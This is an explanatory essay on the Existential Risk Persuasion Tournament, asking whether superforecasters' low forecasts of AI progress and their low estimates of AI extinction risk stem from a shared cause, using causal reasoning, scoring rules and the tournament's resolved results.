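# Do low forecasts of AI progress and low estimates of AI extinction risk share a cause?

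## The two sets of forecasts and the question they raise

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people put probabilities on future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran a series of them in the 2010s, noticed that a few participants beat the rest year after year, and called them superforecasters. Their record comes from mostly geopolitical questions, such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests would break out in a given country. These questions were usually settled within two years. Nobody has yet shown whether the same skill extends to technical subjects or to events eighty years away.

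In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters and experts on particular risks spent four months forecasting and debating threats to human survival. The median superforecaster gave artificial intelligence a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The superforecasters also expected AI to advance far more slowly over the next three years than it did. The same habit of mind may have led to both judgments, or the two may be largely unrelated.

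### Who took part, and how the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some forum posts reverse the last two numbers, including the account of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But that account's own table of AI answers includes 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts by writing to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, Karger explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 500 people applied, and research assistants assessed which of them had expertise in AI, biological risk, nuclear war or climate change. Only 29 or 30 AI experts answered the AI risk questions, so a handful of people could shift the expert median. The experts were also not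 a random sample of their fields. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a reader's comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Self-selection probably affected both groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, and some of the most worried experts may have preferred working on the dangers to spending fifty hours forecasting them.

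Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and everyone revised their forecasts. In the third stage they merged the teams, so that people with very different views had to argue with one another. Finally, each team saw the other teams' conclusions, and members could revise once more. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

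Every participant had to answer the questions about existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The time horizons ranged from under three years to more than thirty, as Tetlock's team had announced in its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The economist Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions. The institute now counts 172, presumably because it treats each target date as a separate question.

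Paying people for accuracy is easy enough when the answer arrives soon. The institute set grant money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A simple example, the Brier score, charges a forecaster (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who privately believes the chance is q then expects to lose

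q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the reported forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. Reporting a probability above or below the one the forecaster believes increases the expected loss.

Such a formula doesn't help with questions about 2100, because few people will work harder today for a payment at the end of the century. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The XPT used reciprocal scoring to address this. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money if their predictions were close to those groups' answers. The hope is that the best way to predict what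 careful people will conclude is to think the question through carefully oneself.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment that offers some evidence for this. In it, 1,500 members of the public answered questions whose answers could be checked. A third were unpaid, a third were paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and a third were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say, which is a form of reciprocal scoring. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But those were short-run questions. On extinction, a whole group can be wrong together, and reciprocal scoring would reward anyone who predicted the shared mistake. The published risk figures are also mostly the participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid for, so the payments could affect those figures only indirectly.

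The institute also paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. Participants wrote more than five million words, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 did fall, from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger advised against making much of this, because experts had dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters and events in the news may also have affected the forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

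### The risk estimates

Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to the end of the species, and the organisers spent about six months on definitions. They settled on two outcomes. Catastrophe meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or cuts the world's population below 5,000. These are the medians that Hadshar gives:

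| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The ratio shrinks for later dates, as one would expect if the groups disagreed partly about when dangerous AI will arrive. This would be weak evidence by itself, because hardly anyone has practice in telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, and Karger concedes that there is very little research on how well people forecast such small probabilities.

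Although the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI was low, at 0.38%, it was their highest for any single cause, about five times their estimate for nuclear war (0.074%). For catastrophe, they ranked nuclear war first, at 4%. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. The question is why the two groups' estimates of AI risk were so far apart.

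### The forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were directly about what AI systems could do. Three of these concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare their systems. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils attempt six hard problems over two days. AI systems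 reached that standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
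| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts also underestimated AI progress, though by less than the superforecasters. On average they gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of about one-quarter, and they gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in eleven. Yet their risk estimate was eight times the superforecasters', so underestimating AI progress does not by itself commit anyone to a tiny probability of disaster.

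The four failures are also connected, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produced the surprising scores on all three benchmarks. Anyone who misjudged how fast those models would improve was likely to be wrong about all three.

Superforecasters were also more conservative than experts on some of the other AI questions. They predicted that the largest AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, while experts predicted $65 million. Karger expected both figures to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off. The superforecasters' median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Karger sees a fair amount of agreement there, since both groups thought AI would become very capable within a few decades. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The AI experts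 gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

### One source or two

Three dispositions could have led the same person to forecast slow AI progress and give a low estimate of extinction risk. Much of AI's recent progress has come from scaling, or training the same kinds of system with more computing power and data. One of the three dispositions is scaling scepticism, the belief that this will stop yielding large gains. Scaling sceptics will expect modest test scores and doubt that machines able to threaten humanity are coming this century.

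A normalcy prior is a broader starting assumption that the world changes slowly and that extreme outcomes are rare. It would lower estimates of the chance of both an early Olympiad gold and extinction, and would fit the superforecasters' doubts about explosive growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economics paper, uses the name "Nothing Ever Changes" for a scenario that it matches to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The economists chose that label, so it is not evidence of what any superforecaster was thinking. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which is better evidence of something general. Karger suspects an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. But he also allows that the risks may really be connected, since better AI could make biological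 or nuclear disaster more likely.

The remaining candidate for a shared cause is distrust of long theoretical arguments. Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the details of the case at hand, while those who take the outside view start from how similar cases turned out. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends heavily on inside-view reasoning about machines that nobody has built. A forecaster who discounts that kind of reasoning may also discount theories that AI is about to improve very fast.

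The two judgments may instead have been separate. A superforecaster in 2022 might have underestimated future benchmark scores because they did not follow machine learning closely, and have given extinction a low probability for a reason that high scores on a benchmark like MATH would not weaken. Several XPT teams argued, for instance, that even a hostile superintelligence would find it extraordinarily hard to kill all but 5,000 of some eight billion people, given how many live on remote islands or in isolated tribes.

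Which account is right matters in practice because people already use these numbers. Clancy used the XPT's forecasts of biological catastrophe to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers, and his results changed a good deal depending on which group he believed, as Rodriguez remarked to Karger. The same would hold for AI. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction comes to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million.

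If one disposition produced both judgments, the benchmark and Olympiad results are the only test of it so far, and the superforecasters' poor performance on them removes some of the support for their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk. The experts' 3% would not necessarily be right, since their forecasts of progress were wrong too, and a forecaster can be wrong about the speed of AI and right that humanity will survive it. If the judgments had separate causes, we can learn from the errors how well superforecasters understood machine learning in 2022, but very little about their reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. The difference between the group averages cannot show which account is correct, especially since short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with risk estimates among individual participants.

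## How the two judgments could be connected, and what each explanation predicts

Let S stand for how fast a person expects AI to improve, R for that person's estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and an arrow for influence. A superforecaster whose S and R are both low could have reached them in at least four ways.

A single disposition may lower both forecasts of AI progress and estimates of extinction risk. It could be doubt about scaling, an expectation that the world will stay much as it is, or distrust of theoretical arguments. The two judgments would then be correlated across people even if neither affected the other.

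A forecast of slow progress may instead lower the risk estimate directly (S → R). Someone who expects AI to improve slowly will think dangerous AI is far off, and so will give it less chance of killing everyone by 2100. Anything that changes that person's forecast should then change their risk estimate too.

The two judgments may instead have separate causes, with A producing the low forecast of progress (S) and B the low estimate of risk (R). For example, A might be ignorance of machine learning and B a belief that people in remote places would survive. Correcting the ignorance would then leave the belief, and so the low risk estimate, unchanged.

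The remaining possibility is that forecasters habitually report low probabilities for anything unfamiliar. In 2022, an early Olympiad gold medal for AI and human extinction were both unfamiliar things to forecast. This habit would also be a common cause, but it would affect the numbers people report rather than their beliefs about AI. If it explains the pattern, the low numbers are weak evidence of what the forecasters thought about either subject.

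The structures can also combine. Scepticism about scaling would most naturally give D → S → R, where a general doubt leads someone to expect slow progress, which in turn leads them to estimate a low risk.

### Reichenbach's principle, and the trouble with two groups

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out the logic of common causes in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose that two events A and B happen together more often than chance would allow, so that Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B). Reichenbach's principle is that A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C is the whole explanation, A and B are independent of each other once we know whether C happened:

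Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C),

and the same equation holds when C did not happen. Reichenbach called this "screening off".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates the principle with Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The restaurant has a 10% chance of serving tainted food. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise, or 17% overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill 2.9% of the time, but because they share the bad meals, both are ill 7.3% of the time. Once we know whether the food was bad, learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change the probability that the leading lady is ill.

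Even when both actors are ill, there is a 12% chance that the food was fine and they were unlucky. Similarly, a disposition could link S and R across a whole population of forecasters even if a particular superforecaster gave low answers on both for unrelated reasons.

Researchers could test whether a shared disposition explains the correlation by measuring the disposition directly and comparing people who have the same amount of it. If the disposition is all that connects the two judgments, people's forecasts of AI progress should no longer help to predict their risk estimates. If expecting slow progress directly lowers risk estimates, the forecasts should still help. But they could also still help if the judgments have two common causes and the researchers hold only one fixed, because the other would leave some correlation. So a researcher who measured scaling scepticism and found that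 forecasts still predicted risk estimates would not have ruled out scaling scepticism as a partial cause.

The test also cannot separate the fork S ← D → R from the chain S → D → R, because both leave the same statistical pattern. In each, S and R are correlated overall but independent among people with the same D. The chain is plausible here, since a forecaster might be so impressed by a new language model that they stop assuming the world changes slowly, and then raise their estimate of extinction risk. To tell the two structures apart, researchers have to change S and see whether R changes. Falling air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm, but holding the mercury up would not prevent the storm. If researchers convince people that AI is moving faster and their risk estimates do not change, S was probably not what kept R low.

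The XPT's headline comparison is much weaker evidence than any of this because it covers only two groups. The superforecasters predicted slower AI progress than the experts and gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But across two groups, any traits on which they differ are perfectly correlated, so another difference, such as their ties to effective altruism, would match both judgments just as well.

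Pooling the individual answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one averages one within-group standard deviation higher than the other on both judgments. Within each group, the two judgments are uncorrelated. Pooling the groups raises the variance of each judgment from 1 to 1.25 and the covariance from 0 to 0.25, so the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A moderately strong shared disposition would produce about the same correlation, but in this example it comes entirely from how the organisers recruited.

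In this imaginary case, membership of the superforecaster group would pass Reichenbach's test, because it goes with low S and low R and screens them off from each other. But being listed as a superforecaster doesn't cause anyone to give a low risk estimate. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that an event can satisfy all the conditions without being a common cause. Any useful test therefore has to look for the link among superforecasters and among experts separately.

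Repeated surveys can show a correlation between two judgments simply because both rise over time. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, for example, have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated even though they have no causal connection. Expectations of AI progress and estimates of AI risk could both rise between 2022 and 2026 in the same way. A better test is whether the people who raised their progress forecasts most also raised their risk estimates most.

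Finally, a hidden common cause can always explain a correlation mathematically, so the claim that "something" lies behind both judgments can't be wrong and tells us little. An explanation has to name the disposition and predict what other effects it would have.

### Scaling scepticism

A person's estimate of extinction risk from advanced AI is roughly the product of two probabilities:

Pr(extinction by 2100) = Pr(advanced AI arrives by 2100) × Pr(extinction by 2100 | it arrives).

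Doubt about scaling lowers the first factor but gives no obvious reason to lower the second. Asking scaling sceptics to assume that advanced AI arrives in, say, 2050 sets that doubt aside, so their risk estimates should move close to other people's. If a large gap remains, something other than timelines is responsible.

Differences in timelines could explain only part of the eightfold gap in risk estimates between the XPT's superforecasters and experts. The typical superforecaster's median date for advanced AI was 2060, which implies at least a 50% chance of arrival by 2100. The experts' chance can't exceed 100%, so the chance of arrival could account for at most a twofold difference in risk. A later arrival also leaves fewer years for a disaster before 2100, but the superforecasters' forty years and the experts' fifty-four are too close to explain the rest. This is only a rough bound, because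 group medians do not multiply together as one person's probabilities do.

Scaling scepticism is also specific to AI, so it should have no effect on forecasts of hydrogen prices, pandemics or nuclear war. It should weaken if scaled-up systems repeatedly do much better than sceptics expected, because that gives them a clear reason to change their minds.

Doubts about scaling could still affect someone's estimate of extinction risk even when they are asked to assume that advanced AI arrives. A person who thinks that today's methods will stall, and that only an undiscovered method could produce advanced AI, has to imagine that method. They may think it safer or more dangerous than a very large language model.

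### A normalcy prior

Someone with a normalcy prior should apply it to every subject, and to good and bad extremes alike. They should give low probabilities to a breakthrough in carbon capture, a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, and an unprecedented economic boom, as well as to an AI winning Olympiad gold early. Assuming that advanced AI arrives shouldn't raise their estimate of extinction risk much, since human extinction would still be an extraordinary event in a world with advanced AI.

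Expecting slow change, though, can mean expecting either levels or rates of change to persist. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by ten points a year, one forecaster may expect it to stay where it is, and another may expect it to keep rising by ten points a year. The first assumption leads to underestimates wherever anything is improving, and the second only where improvement speeds up. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that simple rules of both kinds did at least as well as individual forecasters on the resolved XPT questions, so a forecaster could have learned either habit from experience.

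The prediction about other fields is the strongest test of this explanation. If the same people underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean-energy technology, a general expectation of slow change can't fully explain their forecasts, unless they had reasons for optimism about clean energy that outweighed it.

### Distrust of the inside view

The contrast between inside and outside views comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people treat the problem in front of them as unique, base their predictions on plans and scenarios, and neglect the statistics of past cases, which often makes their predictions too optimistic.

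The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's favourite illustration of the outside view was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish fairly soon. Then a colleague, Seymour, thought about similar teams he had known and realised that they had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight, as Collins recounts in *The outside view*. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke. He bases his case for the outside view on the more modest claim that a forecaster who picks the right class of past cases will at least get an answer in the right area.

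A forecaster who distrusts the inside view will discount the case for extinction by AI, which is almost entirely theoretical, and so give a low estimate of the risk. The same forecaster should be less dismissive of the risks from pandemics and wars, which have a historical record. Assuming that advanced AI arrives shouldn't change the forecaster's estimate of AI extinction risk much, because the argument from there to extinction is still theoretical.

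The effect on S is much less clear. The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to extend the trend in past scores. This requires no theory of how language models work and is itself a form of outside view. Someone who distrusted theory and had no other leanings should therefore have forecast AI progress close to the trend line. Their forecasts would have been too low only where progress sped up, and then not by much.

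Forecasts well below the trend need some further explanation, and forecasts of spending on AI training may be an example. The XPT superforecasters expected this spending to grow by roughly 6% to 11% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, while the research group Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. A forecaster could reach the lower range by arguing that rapid growth in spending cannot last, but that argument is an inside view because it relies on claims about how the industry works.

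Calling a forecast an "inside view" or "outside view" does little to identify the method behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had come to use "outside view" for almost anything. The uses he had seen include counting how often something happened in similar cases, extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, giving an idea less credence because it sounds like science fiction, and starting from a "prior" based only on intuition. His list of inside views also includes trend extrapolation, when there is a reason for choosing that particular trend, and one well-known model of AI timelines. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a real class of past cases, and he worried that the shared name gave the other methods a reputation they had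 not earned.

Some readers disagreed, including one commenter who kept the terms because they distinguish looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms. That distinction is sensible and useful here. The observation that larger models have kept scoring higher is a pattern, and an explanation of why they should continue to is a mechanism. But Kokotajlo's complaint still applies to what forecasters wrote. A forecaster who writes "On the outside view, extinction is unlikely" could be relying on a normalcy prior, a dislike of weird ideas, deference to other forecasters, or a count of past cases, and each of these leads to different predictions.

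Even a forecaster who counts past cases must decide which ones to count. One might class AI as a new technology, alongside electricity and the aeroplane, neither of which came near to ending humanity. Another might class it as a new intelligent species and compare it to the arrival of humans among other animals, many of which are now extinct. Both would be following Kahneman's advice, but their estimates of R could be very far apart.

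### Small numbers for unfamiliar things

Psychologists have known for decades that people's estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. Karger and colleagues explain that people tend to give too much weight to a remote possibility when a question draws attention to it, and to ignore it otherwise. The researchers wanted participants in existential-risk tournaments to get used to probabilities below 1% by practising in simulated worlds first.

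Ordinary tournaments give forecasters little practice at telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, partly because of how they are scored. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.1% when you believe 1% adds (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, to your expected loss. Reporting 50% when you believe 40% adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. Karger and colleagues preferred a logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, the two errors add much closer amounts, about 0.014 and 0.020. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent Brier record without learning to distinguish between very small probabilities.

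If the pattern comes from a habit of writing small numbers, the answers should depend on how the question is asked. People with the habit should give a low probability to any outcome that sounds strange, including good news or an unexpected halt in AI progress. Asking for a likely date or test score instead of a probability should remove most of the effect, whereas a real normalcy prior would affect those answers too. Asking separately about several routes to extinction should raise the total probability.

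### Why the direction of the error matters

To test these explanations, we need to measure how far each person underestimated AI progress. We can use signed error, which is the forecast minus the actual result. Suppose a system scores 70% on a benchmark, and one forecaster predicted 50% while another predicted 90%. Their signed errors are −20 and +20 points, so we can tell that only the first underestimated progress. Accuracy alone would not distinguish them, because both were wrong by 20 points.

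Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, a paper that Tetlock co-wrote, break accuracy into three parts. They treat an event as depending on a hidden quantity Z\*, and say that it happens when Z\* is above zero. The forecaster forms an impression of that quantity, Z₀. Then

bias = E[Z₀] − E[Z\*]
information = Cov(Z₀, Z\*)
noise = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z\*),

where E is an average, Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together.

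They use coin tosses to distinguish bias, information and noise. The chance that two fair tosses both come up heads is 25%. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is biased because it is too high on average over many rounds. Someone who sees the first toss will say 0% or 50%, depending on how it landed. These answers vary with the actual outcome, so the variation reflects information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has no connection to the outcome.

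A tendency to expect slow AI progress is a bias in this sense, and an accuracy score combines it with noise and information. Satopää and colleagues found that the methods that improved forecasts in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, including selecting the most talented people, worked mainly by reducing noise. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence of steady judgment, but weaker evidence that the same person is unbiased on a new subject.

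Pooling questions from every field can also hide a bias about AI. Only four of the 38 resolved XPT questions were about AI's abilities, while many others concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly. A forecaster with a strong normalcy prior might do slightly better than average on the other 34, gaining 0.02 on each, and much worse on the four AI questions, losing 0.17 on each. The gains and losses would each total 0.68, so this forecaster would have exactly average overall accuracy despite a large bias about AI. If such forecasters also gave low risk estimates, there could be a strong common cause but no correlation between overall accuracy and estimated risk.

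Signed error also has limits as a measure of bias. Satopää and colleagues think it is probably impossible to separate bias from noise using a forecast of one event, and four connected events are only a little better. Ignorance can also look like bias. A forecaster who knew nothing about machine learning and guessed from older rates of improvement would have been too low on all four questions, even without a general tendency to expect slow change.

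### How measurement error hides a shared cause

A common cause could affect both judgments considerably and still produce only a modest correlation between them. Suppose a disposition correlates 0.5 with people's expectations of AI progress and 0.5 with their estimates of extinction risk, and nothing else connects the two. The correlation between the judgments would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Researchers never see the judgments themselves, only imperfect measurements. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, and the rest is error. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

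observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

A signed error from four related questions will be a rough measure of anyone's general expectations, so we assume it has a reliability of 0.4. We assume 0.9 for the risk estimate, on the basis that people who have spent months thinking about it would repeat roughly the same number. We should therefore expect to observe a correlation of 0.25 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.15, instead of 0.25.

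*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows this effect in real data. It repeatedly cuts down good psychological measures until they are less reliable, and finds that the correlations between them shrink as the formula predicts. *The reliability paradox* shows that a task can produce a strong effect in almost everyone and still be poor at telling people apart. This applies directly to the AI questions. If nearly all forecasters underestimated the benchmark scores, they clearly erred on average, but the differences between individuals may not be reliable enough to compare with their risk estimates.

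Sampling error could also hide a link. With 160 people, an observed correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.30. If the expected correlation is 0.15, a study of that size would miss statistical significance slightly more often than it reached it. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of finding a significant link. Asking more questions would also help. If four questions give a reliability of 0.4, twelve equally good ones would give about 0.67, and the expected correlation would rise to 0.19.

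If a study of 160 people finds a correlation of exactly zero, the top of the confidence interval is about 0.155. Dividing by 0.6 to correct for measurement error gives 0.26, which is just large enough to be consistent with the shared disposition assumed in the example. A result near zero would therefore be evidence against a strong common cause, but it would not rule out a modest one.

Opposing influences could also hide a link. Close knowledge of machine learning might raise someone's forecasts of progress but lower their estimate of extinction risk, because they see how often the systems fail. That would push the correlation down while a normalcy prior pushed it up, and the two effects could cancel. A missing correlation therefore rules out a causal link only if there are no such opposing influences.

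### The predictions side by side

Simple correlations are a weak test of these explanations, so we have to judge them on several predictions at once. A person's forecasts in other fields are the best check for a normalcy prior, a general expectation that little will change. Risk estimates that assume advanced AI is built help show whether expecting slow progress lowers a person's risk estimate. They can't show whether that expectation came from scepticism about scaling or from something else, because the risk estimate should rise under this assumption in either case. We would also need to know why the person expected slow progress.

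| Explanation | Forecasts of AI progress | Forecasts in other fields | Risk estimate if advanced AI is assumed | Risk estimate after news of faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling scepticism | Too slow | No effect | Rises close to other people's | Rises |
| Normalcy prior | Too slow | Low for fast change and for catastrophe | Stays low | Rises little |
| Distrust of the inside view | Near the trend line | Low for risks argued from theory, less so for risks with a record | Stays low | Rises little |
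| Direct path from slow progress | Too slow, for whatever reason | No prediction | Rises | Rises |
| Separate causes | Too slow, but unrelated to risk within each group | No common pattern | Stays low | No change |
| Small-number habit | Low probabilities for strange outcomes; dates and scores less affected | Low probabilities for anything strange, good or bad | Stays low, but varies with the wording | Rises only as the idea becomes familiar |

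## What the tournament scores show

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether more accurate XPT participants had given higher or lower risk estimates than less accurate ones. It scored participants on the questions that had resolved, divided them into quarters by accuracy, and compared the quarters' median risk estimates. It found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A year earlier, Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected mixed results, with superforecasters and experts each doing better on some questions and the experts possibly doing better on AI.

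Neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have scored at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. Overall accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the experts' 3%.

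The institute's summary is also a weak test of a shared cause. It relates risk estimates to a general accuracy score, based on resolved questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. It gives the AI results by group, but doesn't include a correlation for the AI questions alone or show how far each person's forecasts were too high or too low. If there were a shared cause, the people who most underestimated AI progress should also have given the lowest risk estimates, and we can't tell from these numbers whether they did.

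Even a separate test on the AI questions would have few answers, because participants only had to answer a random selection of the short-run questions. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts about 57 people who gave a date for advanced AI. They included 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts from all fields, only nine of whom specialised in AI. If a benchmark question drew as many answers, a measured correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.26 either way, so researchers could easily miss a modest link.

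### Hydrogen, carbon capture and two simple rules

If superforecasters and experts expected too little change in general, they should have underestimated progress in other technologies too. On climate technology they did the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about the cost of green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity, and about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. These are the median forecasts, with the Olympiad question for comparison:

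| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024, tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |
| Year of AI's first Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2030 | 2025 |

The direct air capture forecast alone is hard to reconcile with a strong, general assumption that the world changes slowly. Unless capacity shrank after 2022, anyone who expected no change would have predicted 10,000 tonnes or less. The median superforecaster predicted 32 times that. The hydrogen forecast is harder to interpret, because costs can rise as well as fall, and $4.50 may have been close to the cost when the superforecasters made their predictions.

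A weaker version of the normalcy prior could still be true: the superforecasters may have been more conservative than the experts on every topic. They expected less progress than the experts on all three questions. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture, where both groups were too optimistic, but less accurate on AI.

The difference could also come from the experts. People who work on carbon capture or AI may expect a lot from their own field. Superforecasters would then look conservative in every field only because they had no attachment to any of them. To separate these explanations, researchers could check whether the superforecasters with the lowest carbon capture forecasts also had the lowest AI forecasts. A normalcy prior that varied from one superforecaster to another would produce that correlation, but enthusiasm among experts would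 not.

The Olympiad dates are also evidence against the idea that superforecasters just write small numbers for unfamiliar things. Here they had to give a year, not a probability, and they were still ten years late. In 2022 they expected a gold medal in about thirteen years, and it came in three. The experts were five years late.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Weak evidence suggests that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

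A rule of predicting no change must have done very badly on the AI benchmark questions, because benchmark scores rose sharply. It still did competitively over all 38 questions, so the AI questions can't have counted for much in the total. Bad AI forecasts would likewise have had little effect on the total score of a forecaster with a strong normalcy prior. The near-zero correlation between accuracy and estimates of extinction risk is therefore compatible with either a shared cause or separate ones.

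### The most and least worried participants

Comparing people's forecasts directly is a better test, because it shows the direction in which they differed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team compared the third of participants with the highest estimates of AI risk to the third with the lowest. The team looked for short-run questions on which the two groups had very different medians, and found few. Karger's impression was that even experts who disagreed about spending on the largest AI training run did not disagree much about risk.

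This is probably the tournament's most direct evidence against a shared cause. If one disposition lowered both progress forecasts and risk estimates, the least worried third should have predicted noticeably lower benchmark scores and smaller training runs. The evidence is not conclusive, because a question with 57 answers would leave only about 19 people in each third, and medians from such small groups could hide a moderate difference.

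People can also agree about the next two years while expecting very different things by 2050. Karger pointed out that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. If one forecaster expects some measure of AI ability to grow each year by 20% of its 2022 level, and another expects it to grow each year by 20% of its latest level, they predict 1.40 and 1.44 times the 2022 level after two years. By 2050 they predict 6.6 and about 165 times that level. If estimates of extinction risk depend mainly on beliefs about the later decades, short-run forecasts would show very little of the link between expected progress and risk.

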